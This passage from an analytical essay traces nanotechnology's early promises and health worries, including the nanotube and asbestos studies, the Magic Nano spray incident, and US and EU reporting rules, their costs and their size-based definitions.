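All of these are made in far smaller amounts, by weight, than carbon black, a fine soot that strengthens tyres. Factories make about 10 million tonnes of it a year, and its particles are small enough to count as a nanomaterial. Klaessig compares this with estimates of somewhat more than 250 tonnes of carbon nanotubes and 70 tonnes of nanosilver, two materials that appeared often in NNI literature. Nanotube production has since grown to thousands of tonnes, largely because battery makers add the tubes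 to electrodes to help them conduct electricity, but it is still far below carbon black production. Demand for nanotubes grew slowly at first, and the National Research Council cites a Cientifica estimate that nanotube factories were using no more than half their capacity in the mid-2000s.

The NNI's plan of 2000 assumed that major markets for nanotechnology did not yet exist, even though it mentioned $34 billion of catalysts and $34 billion of magnetic memory, and it overlooked carbon black. Supporters could therefore call the field new when they asked for money and enormous when they reported on its progress. The ambiguity also made safety warnings unclear, because "nanoparticles" might refer to a new kind of carbon tube or to carbon black, which tyre workers had handled since the 1930s.

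### The Royal Society's worries

The Royal Society's 2004 report, which had set grey goo aside, was also the most careful early study of more ordinary risks. A working group of the Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering wrote it at the British government's request. The group judged that most nanotechnologies posed no new risk to health or safety, because the nanoscale parts were fixed inside something larger, like the transistors in a computer, and could not be inhaled.

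The group was concerned almost entirely with manufactured nanoparticles and nanotubes that were free to move. People have always breathed some nanoparticles, for instance in smoke, but manufacturers were now designing particles with new surfaces and shapes. The group said that small particles might be more toxic because they have more surface area for a given weight, and that long, thin nanotubes might behave like asbestos. It expected workers to be the most exposed. It found almost no evidence about effects on wildlife or the wider environment.

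The group therefore advised factories and laboratories to treat free nanoparticles as hazardous, and advised everyone to avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible. It wanted an independent committee to check them before companies put them in products such as cosmetics, but it saw no case for a moratorium on research. Its claims about risk were modest, and it carefully separated what it knew from what it suspected.

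It was also right that too few people were studying the risks. *Review of the OSHA Framework for Oversight of Occupational Environments* (Choi and Ramachandran, 2009) cites a count of about 30,000 scientific papers on nanotechnology in 2005, of which only about 64 dealt with health and safety. Research later caught up somewhat. By Roco's count, American authors alone published 1,185 papers on nanoscale toxicity in 2020.

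### Long nanotubes and asbestos

Asbestos is dangerous largely because of its shape. Immune cells called macrophages clear dust from the body by swallowing it, but a macrophage is only ten or twenty micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) across and cannot swallow a fibre longer than itself. It keeps trying, and releases chemicals that inflame the surrounding tissue. Asbestos fibres don't dissolve, so the inflammation can last for years. Some fibres reach the mesothelium, the thin lining around the lungs and abdominal organs, where they can cause a cancer called mesothelioma.

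In 2008 Craig Poland, Ken Donaldson and their colleagues tested whether carbon nanotubes do the same. They injected 50 micrograms of material into the abdomens of mice, directly against the mesothelium. Some mice got long, fairly straight nanotubes, while others got short or tangled ones. For comparison, the researchers gave other mice long or short fibres of brown asbestos, carbon black, or the injection liquid alone. They checked for inflammation after a day and for scar-like lumps called granulomas after a week.

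The long nanotubes caused inflammation and granulomas much as long asbestos did. New Scientist reported the similarity in *Nanotubes could cause lung disease like asbestos* (2008), a headline that claimed slightly more than the experiment showed. The short and tangled nanotubes, the short asbestos and the carbon black had little effect. The comparison with other forms of carbon makes the study persuasive because it suggests that length and stiffness cause the harm and that small size alone is not enough.

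The researchers called it a pilot study, and it had clear limits. The mice had nanotubes injected into the abdomen, which is not how workers are exposed. The single dose was equivalent by body weight to about 175 milligrams in a 70-kilogram person. As Discover pointed out, nanotubes could pose a similar risk to asbestos only if enough of them got into the air and then travelled from the lungs to the mesothelium. A week of inflammation also did not show that the mice would have developed cancer.

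Later experiments filled some of these gaps. In the same year a Japanese team found mesothelioma in mice injected with a much larger dose of long nanotubes, although the strain was prone to cancer. In 2016 another Japanese group reported that rats that breathed MWNT-7, a stiff type of nanotube, for two years developed lung cancer at a higher rate, but none developed mesothelioma of the lung lining. The lowest concentration that clearly raised the cancer rate was 0.2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, 200 times the limit that the American workplace safety institute recommends.

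In 2014 the International Agency for Research on Cancer classified the nanotube MWNT-7 as "possibly carcinogenic to humans", but found too little evidence to classify other nanotubes. Carbon black is in the same "possible" category, so the classification is little help in comparing their risks. In 2022 the risk committee of the European Chemicals Agency proposed a stronger category, presumed human carcinogen, for thick, rigid nanotubes at least five micrometres long.

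In 2026 toxicologists still have little evidence from people. Mesothelioma usually appears several decades after exposure to asbestos, and few people worked with nanotubes before 2000, so a lack of cases would not yet show that nanotubes are safe. The animal evidence supports a warning about long, stiff, durable fibres that people might inhale, but not about nanomaterials in general. The zinc oxide and titanium dioxide in sunscreen, for example, hardly get through healthy skin.

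The safety of swallowing titanium dioxide is more disputed. Food companies have long used it as a white colouring, and some of its particles are nanoscale. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority could no longer rule out that it damages DNA. Reviewers in Britain and Canada looked at much the same evidence and were not persuaded that it was dangerous. Two decades of research have answered some of the Royal Society group's questions, but no single answer applies to all small particles.

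### The trouble with Magic Nano

In late March 2006, Germans who had used Magic Nano, a new spray for sealing bathroom tiles and glass, began to have trouble breathing. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) knew of 39 cases when it published its first warning, *Exercise caution when using "nano-sealing sprays" containing a propellant!* Six people had fluid in their lungs and needed hospital treatment. The BfR, like nearly everyone else, described the product as containing nanoparticles.

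Within a week the story had become an argument about nanotechnology as a whole. ETC Group (2006), a campaign organisation that had called for a worldwide moratorium on nanotechnology research in 2003, repeated the call and demanded a recall of consumer products with engineered nanoparticles, though it described Magic Nano as only "purportedly" a product of nanotechnology. Experts met on 7 April to examine the cases, which by then numbered 97, but BfR's *Cause of intoxications with nano spray not yet fully elucidated* (2006) reported no clear result.

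At a meeting with the institute on 23 May, the companies that made the spray explained that it contained no nanoparticles. Two specialist laboratories had tested the sprays for the institute and found the same, according to *Nano particles were not the cause of health problems*. The "nano" in the name referred to the very thin film that the spray left on the tiles (BfR, 2006). More than 110 people had reported symptoms by then. *Study shows no nano in Magic Nano* (von Bubnoff, 2006) reported that nobody yet knew what had made them ill.

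The injuries were real, and a warning about the spray was justified. Blaming nanotechnology was an understandable mistake, because the manufacturer had put the word on the can in the hope of benefiting from the excitement about the technology. The episode gave some support to people who wanted stricter rules, because the authorities took almost two months to establish what was in an ordinary bathroom product.

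### Which claims were inflated

Clinton's promise of storing the Library of Congress in a device the size of a sugar cube has more or less been met. The text of the library's printed books would fill about ten terabytes, by a common estimate, and ten one-terabyte memory cards take up less space than a sugar cube. His super-strong material exists only in very small pieces. Researchers who pulled on single nanotubes in 2000 found some that were far more than ten times as strong as ordinary steel, but nobody has managed to preserve that strength in a beam or a car body. Doctors still cannot routinely find tumours of a few cells, because most scans detect only growths several millimetres across, which already contain millions of cells. Clinton's warning that such goals could take "20 or more years" was sensible, but it set no deadline after which a promise could be called broken.

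Roco was bolder about dates, and some of his were too optimistic. He told the National Research Council to expect complex three-dimensional nanosystems around 2010, and products made of molecules with individually designed structures and roles around 2015. On a generous reading, the lipid nanoparticle might count as the second kind, since its different lipids do different jobs. But the Covid vaccines that use it came five years later than he forecast, and the molecular machines he also had in mind are still in laboratories.

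The main fault of the trillion-dollar forecast was its size. Chips, catalysts and drugs were valuable, but presenting their combined sales as the product of one new technology was misleading. The main claims about risk were better supported. The Royal Society's group had good reason to worry about free particles and long fibres, and later experiments supported the comparison with asbestos for some nanotubes. Campaigners went beyond the evidence when they extended these worries to all engineered nanoparticles.

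The inflated market forecast may also have inflated estimates of the danger. Choi and Ramachandran repeat an estimate that about two million new workers would be exposed to engineered nanoparticles over the following decade. This figure probably came from the NSF's forecast, which also predicted two million workers. But the NSF was counting everyone who would make products that depended on nanotechnology, and many of them would never handle a loose nanoparticle.

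## What governments did and what it cost

The backlash against nanotechnology cost companies less than is usually claimed. Campaigners demanded bans and governments wrote rules, but no government granted the campaigners' main demand. The American reporting rule cost companies very little. The European rules cost more, but they arrived slowly and with some support from the chemical industry.

### What campaigners demanded and what they got

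ETC Group, which later seized on the Magic Nano injuries, made the broadest demands. In July 2002 it called for an immediate moratorium on the commercial production of new nanomaterials. According to The Kurzweil Library's *Call for moratorium on commercial nanomaterials* (2002), the group cited a claim made at a US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) meeting that nanoparticles had been found in the livers of research animals.

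ETC Group repeated the call for a moratorium in January 2003 in *The Big Down* (2003), an 80-page report for campaigners and policymakers. This time the group also wanted governments to shut down all research on molecular manufacturing and the United Nations to lead monitoring of corporations (Semiconductor Digest, 2003). Nanotechnology officials replied that the report raised important questions but its recommendations were misguided. In April, ETC Group's *Size Matters!* (2003) extended the proposed moratorium to synthetic nanomaterials in laboratories, at least until governments had adopted safety practices for research.

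No government adopted a moratorium on production or research. The closest measure was a private one. In 2008 the Soil Association, which certifies organic products in Britain, barred manufactured nanoparticles from goods that carry its label. Governments did more to address ETC Group's other complaint, that companies were rushing products to market without any open process of review. Most of the later rules required companies to disclose what they were making or selling.

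Friends of the Earth, an international environmental network, focused on products people ate or put on their skin. In 2006 its American branch joined a petition asking the US Food and Drug Administration to regulate nanoparticles in sunscreens and require labels. The agency took six years to answer and rejected the main requests. In Australia the network published shopping guides to sunscreens without nanoparticles. Cancer specialists there worried that the campaign would put people off sunscreen altogether, a serious risk in Australia. If that happened, exaggerated fear caused harm that no estimate of regulatory costs would include.

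Street protests were rare. In 2005 a few nearly naked activists demonstrated in a Chicago clothes shop that sold stain-resistant "nano" trousers. The following year about a thousand people marched in Grenoble against Minatec, a new research centre, which opened anyway. The most disruptive protests were in France in the winter of 2009 to 2010, when activists shouted down speakers at a series of public debates on nanotechnology and the organisers had to cancel some of the meetings. France later set up a compulsory register of nanomaterials, but not because of these protests, since parliament had committed to one in August 2009, before the debates began.

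A few people turned to violence. In 2010 Swiss police arrested three activists who had explosives and planned to attack a nanotechnology laboratory that IBM was building near Zurich. In August 2011 a parcel bomb injured two professors at a campus of the Monterrey Institute of Technology outside Mexico City. The group that sent it had written a manifesto against nanotechnology that included a version of grey goo. These were the worst consequences of the fear for individual researchers, but no government restricted the research because of them.

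### A spending law and a request for volunteers

President George W. Bush signed the first American law on nanotechnology, the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, in December 2003. The act authorised about $3.7 billion over four years for five agencies. It requires the government to coordinate the research, study its social and environmental effects, report to Congress every year and submit to outside reviews, but it places no requirements on companies that make or sell nanomaterials.

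The act is still the legal basis of the NNI. The National Science and Technology Council's *National Nanotechnology Initiative Supplement to the President's 2026 Budget* (2026), published in April, serves as the annual report that the act requires. It describes the latest outside review, in which the National Academies advised Congress in 2025 to renew the programme as the "National Nanotechnology Infrastructure" and to concentrate on shared laboratories and instruments.

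EPA began with a voluntary programme, the Nanoscale Materials Stewardship Program, which it opened in January 2008. It invited companies to submit what they already knew about their nanomaterials, and about thirty took part before it ended in December 2009. When EPA (2015) later argued for a compulsory rule, it cited its own estimate that these companies had covered only about 10% of the nanomaterials that might be on sale. Companies had little to gain from volunteering. They had to spend staff time on the forms, and reporting something worrying might invite further questions, while competitors that didn't take part faced neither problem.

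Berkeley's 2006 ordinance had already made disclosure compulsory. Businesses must report what they know about the toxicity of their nanoparticles and how they will handle and dispose of them safely, but they need not run new tests. The requirement appears to remain in the city's code, but few places followed Berkeley's example. Cambridge, Massachusetts, which also has many small laboratories, considered a similar ordinance, but its health department advised against one in 2008.

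### EPA's reporting rule

The main American chemicals law, the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA), has a gap for nanomaterials. A company must notify EPA before it makes a chemical that is not on the national inventory. Some nanomaterials, including many carbon nanotubes, count as new chemicals, so EPA reviews them. But nanoscale zinc oxide has the same molecular identity as ordinary zinc oxide, which is already on the inventory, so a company could start making it without notifying EPA.

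In 2010 EPA opened its file on a rule to close this gap. It proposed the rule in 2015 and published it in January 2017. The Environmental Defense Fund, an American campaign group that wanted the rule, blamed the delay on opposition from industry and other parts of the federal government (EDF, 2017). It was pleased that EPA had dropped proposed exemptions for zinc oxide and nanoclays and refused industry's requests for many more.

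EPA's *Chemical Substances When Manufactured or Processed as Nanoscale Materials* (2017) sets out what companies have to do. A company that makes, imports or processes a solid with particles between 1 and 100 nanometres must report it, provided that the company chose that size for some property the larger form lacks. The report covers:

- the identity of the material and the amount produced
- how the company makes and uses it
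- how workers and other people might come into contact with it
- any studies of its effects on health or the environment that the company already has

Companies had a year to report the materials they were already making. Since then they have had to report each new form once, before they start making it.

The rule exempts companies with sales below $11 million a year, small quantities for research, and nanomaterials that arrive inside finished articles. It does not require new testing or restrict any product. EPA stressed that it was not assuming that nanomaterials were harmful or that they were safe, and that it would judge each one on its own properties. The rule was still in force in November 2025, when EPA's *Consolidation of Certain Reporting and Recordkeeping Under Section 8* merged its paperwork with that of several other rules.

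EPA's older system for reviewing new chemicals has probably been a heavier burden on some American firms. The agency had received 160 nanoscale materials for review by 2015 and more than 275 by 2024. In some cases it limited how a company could use its material, or required animal tests or protective equipment for workers. Those conditions can be expensive, but EPA can impose them on any new chemical, so they are weak evidence of a special reaction against nanotechnology.

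Under American pesticide law, anyone who sells a product with the claim that it kills germs must register it as a pesticide, whatever the size of its particles. In 2008 the EPA fined a California firm $208,000 for making that claim about the nanosilver coating on its computer mice and keyboards.

### Labels, dossiers and registers in Europe

European governments went further. Under the cosmetics law of 2009, a company must notify the European Commission six months before it sells a cosmetic that contains a nanomaterial, unless the law has already approved that material for use as a colour, preservative or sunscreen. If the Commission doubts the material is safe, it can ask a scientific committee to review it. In 2024, fifteen years after the law, this process led to bans on about a dozen nanomaterials in cosmetics, including nanoscale gold, platinum and copper. The bans apply to named substances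 whose safety the committee had examined, and they are among the few outright prohibitions on nanomaterials anywhere.

Since 2013 the EU has also required the word "nano" on the labels of disinfectants and other biocides that contain engineered nanomaterials, and since 2014 in the ingredients lists of foods that contain them. All these requirements are still in force in 2026. In 2022 the EU banned titanium dioxide as a food colouring, but that ban covers the whole additive, not only its nanoscale particles.

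The most demanding measure is a change to REACH, the European Union's main chemicals law. Under REACH, a company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance each year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) and submit a dossier of safety data. The original law covered nanomaterials without mentioning them, so companies could register a substance and leave the agency unsure whether the data applied to its nanoscale forms. Since 1 January 2020, companies have had to describe these "nanoforms" in the dossier and show that each one, or each group of similar ones, is safe to use, which may require new tests. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) 2018/1881* (2018), which made the change, is still in force.

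The EU's revision of the REACH annexes to cover nanoforms took five or six years to get from announcement to vote, according to a timeline an official presented to an industry workshop (Kobe, 2018, *Revision of REACH Annexes to address nanoforms of substances*). The announcement came in 2012 or 2013. The Commission then spent about four years on studies and consultations and published a draft in October 2017. Member state representatives discussed it at five meetings before voting for it in April 2018. By then the first nanotechnology companies were well over a decade old. ECHA (2018) welcomed the vote because it still did not know which registered substances were on the market as nanomaterials, or in what quantities.

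Cefic, the trade association of the European chemical industry, welcomed the change. Its *REACH Annexes amendments to address nanoforms of substances* (2018) called it a "meaningful step" that would reduce legal uncertainty, though it warned that some of the amendments could create more confusion and listed points that needed further work. This response does not fit the story of a backlash very well. Large companies may prefer a demanding rule they understand to a vague one. In the Commission's earlier public consultation on the old requirements, 68% of respondents called them unclear and another 18% very unclear.

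France introduced its own reporting rule without waiting for the EU. Since 2013, anyone who makes, imports or distributes at least 100 grams of a nanoscale substance in France in a year has had to declare the quantity and uses to a national register. Businesses that resell the material to other professional users must also declare it, so one batch can produce several declarations. The threshold is 10,000 times lower than REACH's one-tonne threshold, but the form is much shorter than a REACH dossier and requires no new toxicity tests. French businesses were still filing these declarations every year in 2026. Belgium, Denmark and Sweden later set up their own registers, with different rules about which materials and products to include.

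Campaigners and several governments wanted one register for the whole European Union. The Commission chose a cheaper option, a public website called the European Union Observatory for Nanomaterials, which collects existing information. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2017) accompanied its decision to have ECHA run the site. A single register might have reduced the burden on a company that sells the same powder in four countries, which may now have to comply with both REACH and several national registers.

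### Three kinds of cost figure

Figures for the cost of these rules differ by a factor of more than ten thousand. Some are based on reports that companies filed, some are forecasts, and the largest is for a programme that never existed.

| Measure | Cost to industry | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| EPA reporting rule, first year | $27.79 million | Estimate made before the rule took effect |
| EPA reporting rule, later years | $3.09 million a year | Estimate made before the rule took effect |
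| EPA reporting rule, based on 2020 to 2023 | $69,280 a year | Actual number of reports, estimated hours and wages |
| Options for changing REACH | €136 million saved to €270 million added | Estimate made four years before the final text |
| Toxicity tests on all existing US nanomaterials | $249 million to $1.18 billion | Hypothetical, since nobody ordered the tests |

The billion-dollar figure comes from Choi, Ramachandran and Kandlikar (2009), in *The Impact of Toxicity Testing Costs on Nanomaterial Regulation*. They estimated the cost of testing every nanomaterial then on the American market, which depended mostly on how dangerous they assumed the materials to be. For the low estimate of $249 million, they assumed that most nanomaterials are safe and would need only simple screening tests. For the high estimate of $1.18 billion, they made the precautionary assumption that every nanomaterial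 would need long-term tests on live animals.

They also had to make up for missing data. Nanowerk's *Calculating the costs of testing for nanotechnology risks* (2009) explains that they collected information on 329 American nanotechnology firms, but the companies did not publish what they spent on nanomaterials or on checking for hazards. The researchers therefore assumed levels of spending for firms of different sizes and took the prices of individual tests from REACH. Under mid-range assumptions about research budgets, testing everything thoroughly would take 34 to 53 years, which implies that the whole industry would spend only about $22 million to $35 million a year on it.

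The $1.18 billion is the cost of a testing programme that Choi and colleagues advised against and no government adopted, so it is not the cost of nanotechnology regulation. They used the figure to argue for testing in tiers, using cheap early tests and existing data to choose which materials need the expensive tests.

EPA's own figures are more useful because one can compare the forecast with what happened. In 2017 the agency expected companies to spend about 360,000 hours on the rule in its first year and 40,100 hours in each later year. It called these estimates conservative, meaning it had tried not to set them too low. Its 2015 proposal had assumed that 295 companies would file 1,823 reports over three years.

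In 2020, EPA's *Chemical-Specific Rules under the Toxic Substances Control Act Section 8(a)*, the estimate the agency had to submit to keep collecting the reports, forecast 285 respondents and costs of $3.07 million a year. Companies then filed 27 reports in three years. When EPA prepared its next estimate, in 2024, it counted only 37 manufacturers and processors that had reported since 2017. It cut its forecast to nine reports a year from about five companies, at a total cost of $69,280. EPA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Proposed Renewal of an Existing ICR Collection* (2024) attributes almost all of this drop to using actual rather than expected submissions. By late 2025 the agency had raised its estimate of the annual cost to $81,135, although the estimated hours had barely changed.

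Even the lower figure is an estimate of what companies spent. EPA counted the reports, but it estimated the cost of each at about $7,700 by multiplying typical wages by about 107 hours of work. The first year must have been more expensive than later ones, since companies had to report all their existing materials at once. If all 37 companies had filed five reports each that year, roughly what EPA had once expected of an average company, they would have spent about $1.4 million, or a twentieth of the forecast.

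The rule's low cost does not prove that it worked. In six years, 37 companies reported under the compulsory rule, hardly more than had joined the voluntary programme. Some firms did not have to report because they were too small or had already given EPA the same information, either as volunteers or in a notice for a new chemical. Others may have ignored the rule or not realised that it applied to them. Whatever the explanation, the rule can't have been a serious burden on American nanotechnology.

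Costs in Europe were higher. Matrix Insight's *A Study to support the Impact Assessment of relevant regulatory options* (2014) estimated for the Commission that testing nanomaterials under REACH as it then stood would cost industry €183 million. Of the changes to the law it considered, clarifying the existing requirements would add about €31 million, requiring additional tests would add €104 million, and the most demanding option would add €270 million, more than doubling the total. A lighter option, with fewer tests and more use of existing data, would save €136 million but would be more likely to miss a hazard.

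The consultants warned that the totals depended on the number of nanoforms and how far companies could apply data from one form to another. The figures also predate the final text by four years, so they indicate the scale of the cost rather than what companies have paid since 2020. In 2012 the Commission valued the world market for nanomaterials at about €20 billion a year. The most expensive option would have cost the equivalent of a little over 1% of one year's sales, although European companies, which make only part of those sales, would have borne most of the cost.

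Average costs can hide the effect on small firms, because a start-up with one unusual material may have to pay for tests whose cost a large company would spread over thousands of tonnes. Matrix Insight found significant concern that the most demanding option, and to a lesser extent the one with additional tests, would make it harder for small European businesses to compete. But it also heard that small firms were more likely than large ones to leave the market because the existing rules were unclear. Estimates of compliance costs leave out products that companies abandon for either reason, so the European rules probably cost more than the testing alone.

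EPA expected its reporting rule for PFAS to cost far more than its rule for nanomaterials. PFAS are a large family of long-lasting chemicals found in non-stick pans, waterproof clothing and firefighting foam. In 2019 Congress told EPA to collect information about them under the same section of TSCA that the agency had used for nanomaterials. The resulting 2023 rule applies to companies that made or imported PFAS, or articles containing them, in any year from 2011 to 2022. EPA estimated that the work would take 11.6 million hours and cost about $800 million (Manufacturing Dive, 2025). That cost is nearly 29 times the forecast for the first year of the nanomaterials rule, and more than 10,000 times the annual cost that EPA calculated from the nanomaterials reports it actually received.

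Much of the difference comes from scope. Under the PFAS rule, a clothing company that imports waterproof jackets would have to find out whether those it imported as far back as 2011 contained PFAS, while the nanomaterials rule exempts finished articles and small businesses. The PFAS rule has also met far more resistance. In November 2025 EPA proposed exemptions that it said would save companies $786 million to $843 million, nearly the whole cost. It has postponed the start of reporting four times, most recently to January 2027 at the latest. In late November 2026, Bergeson (2026) was still explaining the uncertainty to companies in *What Is Happening with EPA's TSCA Section 8(a)(7) PFAS Reporting Rule?* The PFAS figures are also forecasts, and EPA's forecasts can be much too high, as the nanomaterials rule showed.

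### What happened to the research money

The federal government did not punish nanotechnology with budget cuts when the excitement faded. Federal spending on the field fell from about $1.9 billion in 2010 to around $1.5 billion by the middle of the decade, but Congress was holding down many kinds of spending during that period. Spending later recovered, reaching $2.25 billion in 2024.

Funding has shifted somewhat toward applications, devices and systems, which received less than 24% of the money in 2016 and more than 38% in 2024. The Food and Drug Administration has increased its nanotechnology spending from just under $8 million a year to between $11 million and $12 million, because companies are sending it more medical products to review. These changes suggest that the field is maturing and that the government has not abandoned it.

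Safety research grew after the early warnings. In fiscal 2004 the NNI agencies spent $8.5 million on the health and environmental effects of nanotechnology, less than 1% of the programme's budget. In 2024 they spent $53.9 million, or 2.4% of the total, on what the National Science and Technology Council calls "responsible development". That category also includes work on ethical and social questions, so the increase in safety research was smaller than the difference between these figures. The spending did not burden companies and, if anything, helped them by paying for studies they would otherwise have had to commission or do without.

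For 2026 the Trump administration proposed cutting spending on responsible development to $15.5 million, which after inflation is close to the safety budget of 2004. It proposed cutting the NNI as a whole to $1.449 billion, a third less than the estimate for 2025. The two largest civilian cuts would be to the nanotechnology budgets of the National Science Foundation, from $404 million to $131 million, and the National Institutes of Health, from $762 million to $459 million. The workplace safety institute that recommended exposure limits for nanotubes would lose all $8 million of its nanotechnology funding.

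The proposed cuts do not seem to be a delayed punishment for nanotechnology's broken promises. They were part of broader reductions, in which the administration wanted to cut the entire budget of the National Science Foundation by more than half and that of the National Institutes of Health by about 40%. The same request would raise nanotechnology spending at the Department of War, the administration's name for the Defense Department, from $361 million to $394 million. The budget document also praises nanotechnology as a foundation for AI chips, quantum computing and advanced manufacturing. All these figures are a request to Congress, which decides what the agencies can spend.

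### Investors lose patience

Private investors reacted faster than governments. In 2004 Nanosys, a California company that owned or licensed hundreds of patents and patent applications, planned to raise about $100 million by selling shares to the public. It admitted in its prospectus that it had no products to sell and did not expect any for several years. In August it withdrew the offering and blamed market conditions. NanoDynamics, which made nanomaterials and fuel cells in Buffalo, New York, called off its own offering in 2007 and went bankrupt two years later.

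Venture investors took longer to retreat. By Lux Research's count, they put about $1.4 billion into nanotechnology start-ups in 2008 and only about $800 million in 2009. The financial crisis also cut all US venture investment by more than a third that year, so disappointment with nanotechnology can explain only part of the drop. A123 Systems, which made batteries with nanoscale electrode materials, still managed to raise about $380 million by selling shares in September 2009, but it filed for bankruptcy in 2012 after a costly recall.

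Regulation had little to do with any of this. When Nanosys withdrew its share offering, Berkeley's ordinance was two years away and EPA's reporting rule was more than twelve years away. Nanosys survived and eventually found a large market for its quantum dots in television screens.

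## Whether the rules missed their target

A rule that costs companies little can still burden harmless products or overlook dangerous ones. Most of the nanomaterial rules use particle size as a *proxy threshold*, a measurable cut-off that lawmakers choose because the risk itself is hard to measure. Some AI laws use training compute in a similar way. Particle size is only a loose guide to risk. All the nanotubes in the mouse experiments of 2008 were narrow enough to count as nanoscale, but only the long, stiff ones did much harm.

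### Where regulators drew the line

Klaessig points out that the NNI's definition does not specify which "unique phenomena" appear between "approximately" 1 and 100 nanometres, or whether properties change gradually or abruptly. This hardly matters to a grant agency, since a chemist with interesting particles of 120 nanometres can still apply. But a manufacturer has to know whether a law covers its powder, and a court would not accept "approximately". Two standards bodies, ASTM International and ISO, struggled with "unique phenomena" and settled on definitions based mainly on size.

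The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 18 October 2011 on the definition of nanomaterial* defines a nanomaterial as a natural or manufactured material in which at least half of the particles, by number, measure between 1 and 100 nanometres in at least one dimension. The Commission wanted the definition to apply "without regard to hazard or risk". As a recommendation, it is legally binding only where a particular law adopts it.

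The Commission openly acknowledged that the numbers were arbitrary. Its scientific advisers had found no evidence that 100 nanometres was the right upper limit. They suggested a cut-off of 0.15% of particles, which the Commission raised to 50% because so many ordinary materials would otherwise have counted as nanomaterials. Individual laws could set a cut-off as low as 1% where there was a specific concern about health or the environment.

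The 2011 text also let companies classify a dry powder by its surface area instead of counting its particles. A powder counted as a nanomaterial if it had more than 60 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, which is the ratio for cubes 100 nanometres wide.

In 2022 the European Commission revised the definition but kept the 100-nanometre limit and the 50% count. Its *Commission Recommendation of 10 June 2022 on the definition of nanomaterial* (2022) limits the definition to solid particles, because droplets in a spray or an emulsion keep changing size. The new wording, which appears in the Swiss Federal Office of Public Health's *Nanomaterials*, also excludes any material with less than 6 square metres of surface per cubic centimetre, the ratio for cubes 1,000 nanometres wide. The French safety agency ANSES called the revision too restrictive and warned that it could weaken health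 and environmental protection. REACH still used the 2011 version in June 2025, according to the Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's scientific service.

The 2017 American reporting rule covers only solids that a company made at the nanoscale for some property that larger particles lack. Particles between 1 and 100 nanometres must also make up at least 1% of the material by weight. The EPA said these conditions only identify what companies must report and do not define a nanoscale material.

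The US Food and Drug Administration declined to write a legal definition. In its guidance for companies, FDA (2014) asks whether a product was engineered to have a dimension or structure of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres, and whether it was engineered to have properties that depend on its size, at any size up to 1,000 nanometres. FDA explained that the science did not show a single size above which such properties stop for all materials. If the answer to either question is yes, the company and the agency should look more closely at the product, but the guidance is not binding.

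| Definition | Size in nanometres | Share of the material | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| NNI | About 1 to 100 | Not stated | Unique phenomena that enable new applications |
| EU, 2011 | 1 to 100 | At least 50% of particles, by number | None |
| EU, 2022 | 1 to 100 | At least 50% of particles, by number | Solid particles, with at least 6 m² of surface per cm³ |
| EPA, 2017 | 1 to 100 | At least 1% by weight | Solid, with a size-dependent property that is a reason for making it |
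| FDA, 2014 | About 1 to 100, or up to 1,000 | Not stated | Engineered, and above 100 nm the properties must depend on size |

*Comparative assessment of nanomaterial definitions and safety evaluation considerations* (Boverhof, 2015) compared governments' proposed definitions of nanomaterials and found that even their size limits were inconsistent.

### One powder under two laws

Suppose a powder contains equal numbers of spheres 50 and 500 nanometres across, all made of the same substance. Half the particles are nanoscale, so the powder just meets the EU's threshold of 50% by particle count.

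The volume of a sphere grows with the cube of its diameter, so a large sphere weighs (500 ÷ 50)³ = 1,000 times as much as a small one. By weight, the small sphere in each pair makes up only 1 part in 1,001, or about 0.1%. That is well below EPA's 1% cut-off, so a company could sell the powder in the United States without reporting it.

The EU's 2022 surface test makes no difference here. For spheres, the surface area per unit of volume is 6 × (50² + 500²) ÷ (50³ + 500³), or about 12 square metres per cubic centimetre, twice the minimum. The American result is also hard to change by adding small particles. Even if nine in ten particles were nanoscale, they would make up only 0.9% of the weight.

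Which law is right about this powder depends on how the powder does harm. If the danger comes from chemical reactions on the surface, the small spheres hardly matter, because they provide only 1% of the total surface. If it comes from small particles entering cells that larger ones cannot, their number matters more than their weight, and EPA's method would miss them. The European Commission preferred counting particles because a small fraction of the mass can contain most of them. EPA admitted that a few very large particles can distort a measurement by weight, but it chose weight because more companies already had the data. It took its 1% cutoff from the rules on workplace chemical labels.

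The two laws also treat clumps differently. If particles of 20 nanometres have fused into clumps 300 nanometres across, the EU counts the small particles, partly because they may break free later. The EPA measures the clumps, so the material isn't reportable under its rule.

Nanomaterials are hard even to measure. The chemical industry complained that no approved measurement methods existed when the EU definition appeared in 2011, according to Chemistry World's *Report concludes that companies will need lots of methods to define nanomaterials*. The Commission had conceded in the definition's text that different methods might not give comparable results. Fourteen years later, its scientists were still producing reference powders, including one of titanium dioxide, to make such tests more reliable.

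EPA's test for when a changed material needs a new report is flawed because it is stricter for companies that measure more precisely. A company must report again if it alters its process to change the material, and if both the average particle size and some other property, such as surface area, shift by more than seven standard deviations of the measurements. In EPA's example, a powder has 50 square metres of surface per gram with a standard deviation of 5, so its surface area would have to reach 85. A company with a better instrument and a standard deviation of 1 would reach the limit at 57.

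### What a promise of novelty does to a safety review

Klaessig offers an explanation for why regulators found nanomaterials so awkward. Under TSCA, EPA has 90 days to review a new chemical, and companies often submit little toxicity data. The agency's staff fill the gaps with results for similar compounds already on the market. If a new solvent closely resembles three old ones, toxicity data on the old ones are a reasonable guide to the new one.

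That method depends on resemblance, but nanotechnology's promoters had promised novelty. The 2003 act that funded the research referred to "fundamentally new molecular organization, properties, and functions". A reviewer who took this literally could not tell whether a similar compound existed, or whether the standard tests would detect the new properties, which might even include toxicity. With no comparison to rely on, the agency could ask for new data on the material itself, or limit people's contact with it until the data arrived.

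In *Toxic Substances Control Act Inventory Status of Carbon Nanotubes* (2008), EPA announced that it generally considered carbon nanotubes distinct from graphite and the other forms of carbon on its inventory, so they counted as new chemicals. The law firm WilmerHale warned clients in *US EPA Announces March 2009 TSCA Enforcement Campaign* that EPA planned to enforce this view aggressively starting in March 2009.

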